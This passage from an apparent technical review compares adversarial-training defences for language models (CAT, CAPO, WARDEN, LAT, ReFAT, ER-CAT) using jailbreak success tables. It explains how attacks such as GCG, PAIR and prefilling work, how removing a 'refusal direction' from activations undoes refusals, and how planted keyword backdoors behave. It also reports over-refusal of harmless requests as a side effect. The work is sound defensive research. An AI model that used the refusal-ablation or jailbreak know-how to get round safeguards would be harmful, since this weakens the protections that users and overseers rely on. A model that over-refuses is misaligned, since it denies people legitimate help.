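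In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, the loss did little without the perturbation. When they trained with the same loss on unperturbed requests, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one request, on Gemma and rose by the same amount on Phi-3-mini. Training with perturbations cut the success rate from 70% to 17.5% on Gemma and from 25% to zero on Phi-3-mini.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with unperturbed requests. They trained Llama 3 8B with a towards term and an away term, and GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9%, although PAIR's rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. Their model, loss, refusals and training requests all differed from those in the CAPO experiment, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference in results.

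### Preserving the model's own answers

CAT's utility term is a cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to reproduce the answers in the dataset. If those answers are worse than the model's own, this training can reduce the abilities the term is meant to preserve. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that the utility data may shift the model's predictions on unrelated tasks.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried an alternative that penalises changes in the model's predictions:

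$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{u\in D_u}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid u)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the original model would begin an answer with "The" 60% of the time, "A" 30% of the time and another word 10% of the time, while the answer in the dataset begins with "A". Cross-entropy keeps falling until "A" has a probability of 100%. The KL loss is lowest when the trained model keeps the original probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%. It starts at zero because the two models are identical before training, and it grows only if the other loss terms change the model's answers. Calculating the KL loss requires running the original model too, which adds some computation.

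Sheshadri and colleagues used cross-entropy for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for Llama 3, and found that the penalty generally gave better results. They suggest that it helps most when the model is better than the data. Hu and colleagues adopted the penalty for DAT after it gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness in their preliminary experiments.

Hu and colleagues also removed the cut-offs and found that this made the models more robust. Without the cut-offs, nothing in the away term limits its growth, so keeping the model usable depends on the KL penalty, the weights and the length of training. They made both changes in the version of CAT that they compared with DAT, and used equal numbers of ordinary and harmful requests instead of seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.

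| Method and model | Towards, away and utility weights | Utility term | Cut-offs (towards, away) | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT (2024), Llama 2 7B | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Cross-entropy | 0.5, −7.5 | 87.5% |
| CAT (2024), four other models | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Cross-entropy | 0.5, −5 | 87.5% |
| CAT in the DAT comparison, Llama 3 8B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | KL | None | 50% |
| CAT in the DAT comparison, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.7, 0.3, 0.25 | KL | None | 50% |
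| DAT, Llama 3 8B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 | KL | None | 50% |
| DAT, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.7, 0.3, 0.25 | KL | None | 50% |

A KL penalty and a cross-entropy loss have different scales, so a weight of 0.25 on one is not comparable with a weight of 1 on the other. The lower utility weights in the later rows therefore do not mean that Hu and colleagues cared less about usefulness. On Llama 3, however, DAT's KL penalty has almost twice the weight of CAT's, so the two runs differ in this weight as well as in their prompts.

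Fu and Wang left CAT's three terms as they were and added a fourth, ER-CAT's penalty on the model's table of embeddings.

### WARDEN and the hardest examples

All these losses average over the harmful requests in a batch, so the average can look good even if the model resists the attack on most requests but fails badly on a few. Zhang and colleagues developed WARDEN to give these failures more weight. It keeps the perturbations and utility term of the method it extends, and changes only how it combines the adversarial losses.

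WARDEN looks for the set of weights on the examples that makes the weighted loss as high as possible, but limits how unequal the weights may be. The limit is a KL divergence of at most r from equal weights. (Zhang and colleagues call this radius ε, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation radius.) For a batch of B examples with losses L₁ to L_B, the search reduces to a problem with one unknown, λ:

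$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)\right\}$$

This is a log-sum-exp loss, named after the operations in it. In each model update, an example's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)). A large λ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small λ concentrates them on the examples with the highest losses. The small positive constant κ discourages unequal weights and prevents division by zero when λ is zero.

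If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, ordinary averaging gives each a weight of 25%. The hardest example's weight rises only to 29% when λ + κ is 10, but to 71% when it is 1. With a radius r of 0.1, that weight can't exceed about 46%, so the model still learns from the other three.

Zhang and colleagues set λ in two ways. One version learns it gradually, along with the model's weights. The other solves the equation again at every training step, so that λ suits the current batch. They tested both versions on four models, using 40 requests from HarmBench and four attacks: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives the average success rate over the four attacks and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

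| Base method and model | Attack success: base | WARDEN, learned λ | WARDEN, solved λ | Harmless requests answered: base | WARDEN, learned λ | WARDEN, solved λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Mistral 7B | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| CAPO, Zephyr 7B | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| CAPO, Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| CAT, Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
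| CAT, Zephyr 7B | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CAT, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

WARDEN's clearest gain is on Mistral with CAPO, where the average attack success rate fell by more than half and the model answered almost as many harmless requests as before. But CAPO had left this model unusually vulnerable. Even with WARDEN, it complied with 32.5% of direct harmful requests, and CAT without WARDEN was twice as robust on average.

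On Zephyr, WARDEN lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 19 of 40 harmless requests, down from 39. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. CAPO has no utility term to counter this tendency, and WARDEN's extra weight on the hardest harmful requests may have made it worse. Zhang and colleagues name Llama 3 with CAT as the main case of over-refusal, but the number of harmless requests answered fell more on Zephyr.

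WARDEN's gains over CAT are small enough for variation between training runs to matter. Zhang and colleagues tested a published CAT version of Llama 3 and one they retrained themselves. The average attack success rate was 1.3% for the published model and 6.3% for the retrained one, a gap larger than most of WARDEN's improvements over CAT. WARDEN also lowered MixAT's average, from 1.3% to zero on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama 3, but those rates were already low.

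The choice of λ had a large effect in further tests on Mistral with CAPO. With λ fixed at 5, the average success rate was 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN. Learning λ from the same starting value lowered the rate to 36.9%, and solving for it at every step lowered it to 20.6%. The solved values fell quickly during training, which concentrated the weights on the hardest examples sooner than gradual learning did.

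The radius r worked best at about 0.1 in these tests. Larger values made the model less robust, probably because a few examples then dominated each update. The best setting also varied between models and methods, with radii from 0.05 to 0.8 in the main experiments, so WARDEN adds tuning work even though the reweighting takes little computation. WARDEN also can't make up for harmful requests missing from the training data, since it only reweights those already there.

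## Perturbing hidden layers instead of the input

CAT shifts a request's embeddings before the model's first layer processes them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead shifts the vectors passed between the model's layers. Its developers hoped this would also fix failures that nobody knows how to trigger. Their experiments partly support this, but the results depend heavily on the choice of layers and settings. A later team could not reproduce LAT's best-known model.

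### Splitting the network

Each layer of a language model adds an update to every token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and its vectors at a given layer that layer's activations. Each of these vectors has as many numbers as an embedding, so an attack can shift activations with the same kind of gradient steps it uses on embeddings.

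To write down the training objective, split the network after the chosen layer. The first part, f, turns the request x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big)$$

LAT differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where it adds δ. An attack on the input computes g(f(x + δ)), so the shift passes through every layer, whereas LAT computes g(f(x) + δ), so the shift passes through only the later layers. If f is just the embedding table, LAT perturbs the same vectors as CAT. The weight updates can change layers both before and after the point where δ is added.

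The case for perturbing hidden layers is clearest with a backdoor (also called a trojan). Suppose someone has poisoned a model's training data so that a secret keyword sets off harmful behaviour. Adversarial training on text would have to find the keyword. But the keyword works by producing some pattern of activations, so an attack on a hidden layer may be able to produce that pattern without the keyword. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, add that models represent concepts more abstractly in their hidden layers, which should make failures easier to find there. They don't expect real attackers to have access to the activations.

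Many patterns of hidden activations don't correspond to any possible input, so training on perturbed activations may teach the model to resist states it will never be in. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues kept the perturbed activations between the lowest and highest values that occurred in the unperturbed batch.

### Untargeted attacks on unknown backdoors

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which only raise the loss on the correct output. They planted backdoors in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data without the triggers. During fine-tuning, they compared LAT with attacks on the input and with random shifts of the activations. In the two text tasks, the input attacks shifted the embeddings, so these experiments directly compare attacking the embeddings with attacking the hidden layers.

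LAT's advantage was much larger on images than on text. For an image classifier, the researchers plotted ordinary accuracy against robustness and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. LAT improved this area by 68% more than training on perturbed images did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's improvement was only about 1% greater than that from training with embedding attacks.

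The third task used Llama 2 7B Chat. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts and planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that made the model produce a nonsense string. They then trained it on desirable texts alone, with LAT applied at layer 4. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did with one dataset, but worse with another. In some configurations, all three kinds of training made a backdoor stronger. LAT can therefore weaken a backdoor even when the trainers don't know its trigger, but not reliably. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

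### Targeted attacks on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues turned LAT into a targeted method. With y for the refusal and ŷ for the harmful reply, their attack looks for the shift that minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

CAT's attack uses only the first term, which makes the harmful reply more likely. The second term makes the refusal less likely and matters most when the refusal is almost certain. The model then trains on the same loss with the two replies swapped, plus a term for ordinary conversations.

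The attack shifts activations at four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments), and each layer has its own radius. It shifts them only at the request's tokens, not the reply's, because the attack and the model train on different replies.

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues added hidden-layer attacks to refusal training that already included embedding attacks. They did not test hidden-layer attacks alone. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older method of searching for adversarial tokens, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

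| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The combined training lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. This training took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as many.

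These results give little evidence of how much the hidden layers contributed, because the Llama 3 experiment had no run with embedding attacks alone. The Llama 2 experiment included such a run, and adding the hidden layers made that model more robust on average. However, training with embedding attacks alone had already cut every success rate to 4.3% or less, which left little room for improvement.

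The rates also depend on the grader. The table uses StrongREJECT, an automatic grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54% with HarmBench's classifier, compared with 8.9% with StrongREJECT, although the two graders ranked the training methods similarly.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version of the Llama 3 model with untargeted attacks, which only made the refusal less likely. This version kept more of its general ability than the one trained with targeted attacks, and it resisted most attacks about as well or slightly worse. It did much worse against prefilling and GCG, so targeting a specific harmful reply during training does help.

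### Targeted attacks on backdoors and unwanted knowledge

For the backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models from a competition to find hidden triggers. Each model gave harmful answers when its secret keyword appeared. They fine-tuned the models for 1,024 steps with DPO, the preference loss described above, with and without attacks on layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The training data contained examples of harmful answers but not the keywords.

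A separate reward model scored the harmlessness of the answers. For one of the five models, the score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Without the keyword, the LAT-trained model scored 4.3, so the keyword still had some effect. In a second set of runs, the training data included a competition team's guesses at the keywords. Scores across the five models then ranged from −12.7 to 0.6 after DPO alone and from 0.7 to 3.8 after DPO with LAT. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by a percentage point or less in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

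This is the best evidence that LAT can fix failures whose triggers nobody knows, and it is much more consistent than the earlier untargeted results. But the developers still had to know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like. For example, a backdoor that made a model insert subtle errors into code would need different training data.

The third use was unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, using 100 batches of 16 examples for four steps each. They then tried to restore the knowledge by putting summaries of the books in the prompt. The model's familiarity score on this test was 0.575 originally, 0.116 after unlearning without LAT and 0.039 after unlearning with it. The MMLU score was 1.7 points lower with LAT than without.

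The other unlearning experiment targeted knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Zephyr 7B originally answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. A standard unlearning method, gradient ascent, lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained the models on two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

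Averaged over two unlearning methods and both subjects, this retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models unlearned without LAT and 59.9% in models unlearned with it. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. The quick recovery suggests much of what produced the behaviour was still there.

The method needs only pairs of wanted and unwanted replies, so it can be used on prompts other than harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from a personality questionnaire, using attacks that push the model to agree with undesirable statements.

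### Removing the refusal direction

LAT still has to search for a new perturbation for every batch. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a simple calculation. Their method, ReFAT, builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. To estimate this direction at a given layer, a program averages the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtracts the average for a set of harmless ones. If r̂ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation vector, the program removes the direction from h as follows:

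$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

For example, let h be (2, 1) and r̂ be (0.6, 0.8). The product r̂ᵀh is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the program subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and gets (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to r̂, so it has no component along the refusal direction, and the rest of the model processes the harmful request as a less harmful one.

Yu and colleagues first checked that real attacks have a similar effect by comparing activations before and after successful attacks with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks on three models. All four attacks moved the activations away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working, which shows that they depended on the change.

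They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random directions by how much each weakened the model's preference for refusing, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that affects refusal, so ranking above 99 of them is far easier than ranking above a perturbation found by gradient steps.

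During training, ReFAT removes the refusal direction at all layers for a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The model's activations change as it learns, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This requires no backward passes beyond those of normal fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues tested the defences on 400 harmful requests, ten times as many as most papers on CAT use. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

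| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal direction removed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% | – |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% | 11 + 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 11 + 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 + 1 |

Averaged over the four text attacks, CAT and LAT are nearly equal, at 9.2% and 9.0%, and ReFAT is slightly better at 7.8%. ReFAT's clearest advantage on this model is therefore that it needs only about a ninth as many passes as the others. Its large lead in the column for the removed direction is unsurprising because it trains on that attack. The gain was bigger on Mistral 7B, where the four-attack average was 18.4% with ReFAT and 27.0% with CAT. There was no LAT model for Mistral to compare.

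Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by making the model answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied instructions.

Later methods use the same idea but differ in the details. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that the refusal direction was unstable when recomputed during training, so they calculated it once beforehand. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and also trains the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. They report that attack success rates fell by about 95% across four model families.

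In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) object that ReFAT and DeepRefusal each protect against the loss of only one direction. Their method repeatedly finds a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, removes it together with all those found earlier, and retrains the model to refuse without them. They aim to give the model several independent ways of refusing, so that an attack has to suppress all of them. Across five models, success rates for six attacks averaged 1.6%, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts.

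### Choosing the layer

Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing which layers to attack. After trying many, Casper and colleagues settled on early layers in their two language models (layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier), but attacked activations near the end of the network in their image classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers than from attacking one, and settled on four spread evenly through the network. For one of their unlearning methods, however, attacking just before the layer that the method modifies worked best.

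Other work on language models suggests avoiding the last layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* trained small corrections to the activations of text classifiers under LAT. Corrections in late layers were generally ineffective, while those in early and middle layers worked better. This result is about where to place the defence rather than the attack, and it may not apply to chat models.

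Perturbing every layer can also work poorly. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) studied computational shortcuts that slightly distort activations, and trained models to stay safe under these distortions. Perturbing only the layers most sensitive for safety worked best. Perturbing all layers made the models noticeably worse at predicting text and no safer. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) also concentrates on critical layers, but uses random shifts instead of searching for harmful shifts.

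The radius is just as hard to choose. Casper and colleagues say they could not interpret its size or select it in a principled way, and scaling it to the typical range of each activation made no clear difference. Researchers who later use LAT as a baseline therefore have to pick many settings themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, attacks the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 with a radius of 6, using 16 inner steps and 500 training steps. A poor result for LAT in such a comparison may be due more to the settings than to the method.

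### Attempts to reproduce LAT

For *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues retrained CAT and LAT from public code and tested them against the same attacks. The table gives worst-case attack success rates, the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of these attacks succeeded. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science, and XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

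| Model | Training | Worst-case success | ARC-Easy | MMLU | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0% | 79.1% | 60.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT, retrained | 82.5% | 79.7% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, released | 40.0% | 73.1% | 58.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, retrained | 67.5% | 57.9% | 55.9% | 84.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100% | 81.0% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
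| Zephyr 7B | CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 78.2% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | LAT with KL penalty | 97.5% | 50.3% | 55.4% | 93.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | LAT with cross-entropy | 52.5% | 31.7% | 22.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 83.8% | 77.7% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT, retrained | 92.5% | 84.9% | 76.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | LAT, retrained | 75.0% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 78.8% |

The released LAT version of Llama 3 was far more robust than the one Dékány and colleagues trained with the same public code. The gap of 27.5 points amounts to 11 requests, and chance could explain some of it. When they attacked a single CAT model three times, its worst-case rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. But the two LAT models also differ by 15 points on ARC-Easy, where testing involves no randomness, so the public code and settings evidently did not reproduce the released model.

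On Zephyr, LAT involved a steep trade-off between robustness and general ability. With the KL penalty, the model kept its MMLU score but complied with almost every harmful request. With cross-entropy, it became more robust than the CAT model, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, no better than guessing. Dékány and colleagues saw the same trade-off whenever they tuned LAT on this model. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained only Llama 2 and Llama 3 to resist jailbreaks, so their settings may not suit Zephyr.

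The retrained Llama 3 and Qwen models give a more even comparison between perturbing the input and perturbing hidden layers. LAT had the lower worst-case rate on both, by six or seven requests out of 40, and answered many more of the harmless XSTest requests. CAT did better on the knowledge tests, especially on Llama 3. CAT trained for 760 steps and LAT for 100, and they used different losses, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the layer alone.

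## Why training on perturbed vectors protects against text attacks

CAT never trains on adversarial text, yet it makes text attacks much less successful. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak succeeded an average of 85.6% of the time against the original Zephyr 7B and 5% of the time against the published CAT version. Experiments suggest that the perturbations provide much of this protection, but nobody has fully explained why training on them protects against text attacks, and the most developed theory describes a far simpler kind of model.

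### The gap between shifted vectors and text

CAT protects against text attacks even though its shifts are too small to cover the changes those attacks make. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times CAT's usual radius.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small text model, to its nearest neighbor. Distance here means the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, 30 times the perturbation radius of 0.001 used in that work, and the median distance to the nearest neighbor is 0.106. CAT measures distance differently and uses larger radii, so these ratios don't apply to it directly.

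A guarantee about small shifts therefore gives little assurance about word swaps. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guarantee for token swaps from embedding distances, but that guarantee may not cover swaps between distant tokens. GCG also appends new tokens. A model trained with CAT has to generalise from small shifts of existing tokens to large changes and added tokens.

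### Evidence that the perturbations matter

When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma and Phi-3-mini, GCG's success rate fell sharply only when training included perturbations. Without them, fine-tuning the models to refuse changed the rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

They also tried negative preference optimisation, a loss that trains the model away from an unwanted reply without showing it a preferred one. Without perturbations, this left GCG's success rate unchanged on Gemma and lowered it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini. The unperturbed training changed the models but didn't make them noticeably more robust. Phi-3-mini's MMLU score fell by 4.1 points with CAPO's loss and by 6.4 points with negative preference optimisation.

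A likely reason is that CAPO's loss has a finite target. Once the model prefers the refusal by the required margin on the plain request, training on that request stops changing the weights. The perturbation reduces the margin again, so training continues to adjust them.

This is good evidence for CAPO on two small models, but the comparison used only GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues also did not repeat it with CAT's loss. Perturbations are not always necessary, since Sheshadri and colleagues lowered GCG's success rate using refusal training without perturbations.

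### The correlation between continuous and text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues also measured models' loss on the harmful reply after a continuous attack and after GCG, a text attack. A higher loss means the model is less likely to give the harmful reply, so it is more robust. Across several versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, the two losses had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They suggest that continuous attacks could replace text attacks in training and testing, which would take less compute.

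The correlation seems to rest on four versions of one 2-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their CAPO settings. For four data points, the p-value of a positive correlation r is 1 − r under the standard test, so the p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With seven models, the number they trained for a related comparison, a correlation of 0.99 would have given a p-value below 0.0001.

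A much larger comparison found a weaker but still strong relationship. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests. For each request, six text attacks supplied 727 prompts, and a model failed if any prompt worked. The success rates of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with those of this combined attack. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 1,731 seconds for the six text attacks.

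However, sending the harmful requests unchanged predicted the ranking of the models even better. Its rank correlation with the combined attack was 0.94 across model families, compared with at most 0.90 for embedding attacks and prefilling. Models that refuse plain requests more reliably also tend to resist all kinds of attacks, so robustness to continuous attacks and to text attacks would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The CAPO runs with and without perturbations are better evidence of a causal link because only the perturbations differed.

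### A theory based on in-context learning

Fu and Wang were the first to analyse CAT mathematically. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, if a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (−1, −3) followed by 2, the model should infer the rule "multiply by 3" and answer 6.

The model is a single-layer linear transformer. It combines the examples in its prompt by multiplication and addition, without the nonlinear steps of a real language model. Each prompt contains a query and N examples of a new linear rule. The query and examples are vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution. An embedding matrix W converts each input vector x into an embedding Wx before the layer processes it.

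The two kinds of attack correspond to shifts in different places:

- During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings of all N examples by up to ε each to make the answer as wrong as possible. This stands for CAT's perturbation.
- During testing, the attacker instead shifts the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. This stands for an adversarial suffix made of text.

The comparison with text relies on a standard way of writing tokens as vectors. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token becomes a vector of 32,000 numbers, with a one in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this vector gives the token's embedding. Replacing one token with another always moves the vector a distance of √2, so a text attack can be treated as a limited shift in the original input.

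The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on its loss. The resulting model gives the answer

$$\hat y_q=\frac1N\,YX^\top W^\top\Big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}W\Lambda x_q$$

X contains the example inputs, Y their correct answers and x_q the query. Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and Γ is close to Λ when the prompt is long. Tr(Λ) is the sum of Λ's diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix. The training radius ε appears only in the ε² term, inside the inverse. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, adds a constant in the same place to keep predictions from relying too heavily on unreliable data.

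The effect is easiest to see when every input is a single number with a variance of 1. The embedding matrix is then also a single number, s, and with a long prompt the model's answer is the correct one multiplied by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

With s = 1 and no adversarial training, the factor is 1 and the model gives the correct answer of 6 in the example above. A training radius of 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.8 and the answer to 4.8, and a radius of 1 lowers them to 0.5 and 3. The effect of an attacker's changes to the examples shrinks by the same factor. Relying less on its prompt makes the model harder to manipulate, but also less accurate when there is no attack.

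### The bound and what shrinks it

Fu and Wang's main theorem limits the trained model's average error R under the test attack:

$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The O notation leaves out constant factors. The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions. There are d of them, one per embedding dimension, and σ_min is the smallest.

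According to Fu and Wang, CAT works because increasing ε, the training radius in embedding space, lowers a bound on the damage from attacks on the original input. The bound also shrinks if the attacker changes fewer examples or changes them less, or if the prompt contains more unaltered examples.

The bound is also better when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Suppose an embedding matrix has two singular values, 2 and 0.5, and the training radius is 0.5. The sum of fourth powers divided by the denominator is then about 128. Changing both singular values to 1.25, which keeps their average the same, lowers this ratio to about 2. Keeping the original singular values but doubling the radius to 1 lowers it to about 15.

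The theorem requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the original input. Language models meet this condition if we treat each token as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 4,096 embedding dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. But two features of the bound weaken it as an explanation of CAT.

The O(1) term does not shrink as the radius grows. In the proof it equals Tr(Λ), the average square of the correct answer, which is twice the error of a model that always answers zero. Attacks cannot affect such a model because its answer does not depend on the prompt. For a very large radius, the theorem therefore guarantees only a level of error that this useless model also achieves.

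A larger radius ε does not necessarily lower the bound, because training can also change the embedding matrix. In the one-number example, raising s from 1 to 10 brings the factor back to 0.99 even with a radius of 1, because the shift is then small compared with the embedding.

### ER-CAT, a method derived from the bound

The role of the singular values led Fu and Wang to propose Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT). It adds a penalty to CAT's loss that grows as the singular values spread out from their average σ̄:

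$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i(W)-\bar\sigma(W)\big)^2$$

Here β is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in CAPO. The penalty pushes large singular values down and small ones up. Computing it increased training time by 9 to 36%, depending on the model.

Fu and Wang tested ER-CAT on six models with 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from the older AdvBench. Four of the attacks, GCG, BEAST, GCQ and Zhu's AutoDAN (not the genetic search of the same name), each appended a 20-token suffix. The other two were PAIR and DeepInception, which puts the request into a human-written role-play prompt. Fu and Wang tried each adversarial prompt five times and averaged the results.

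The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks. The win rate measures usefulness. It is the share of ordinary requests for which another language model preferred the tested model's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
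| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
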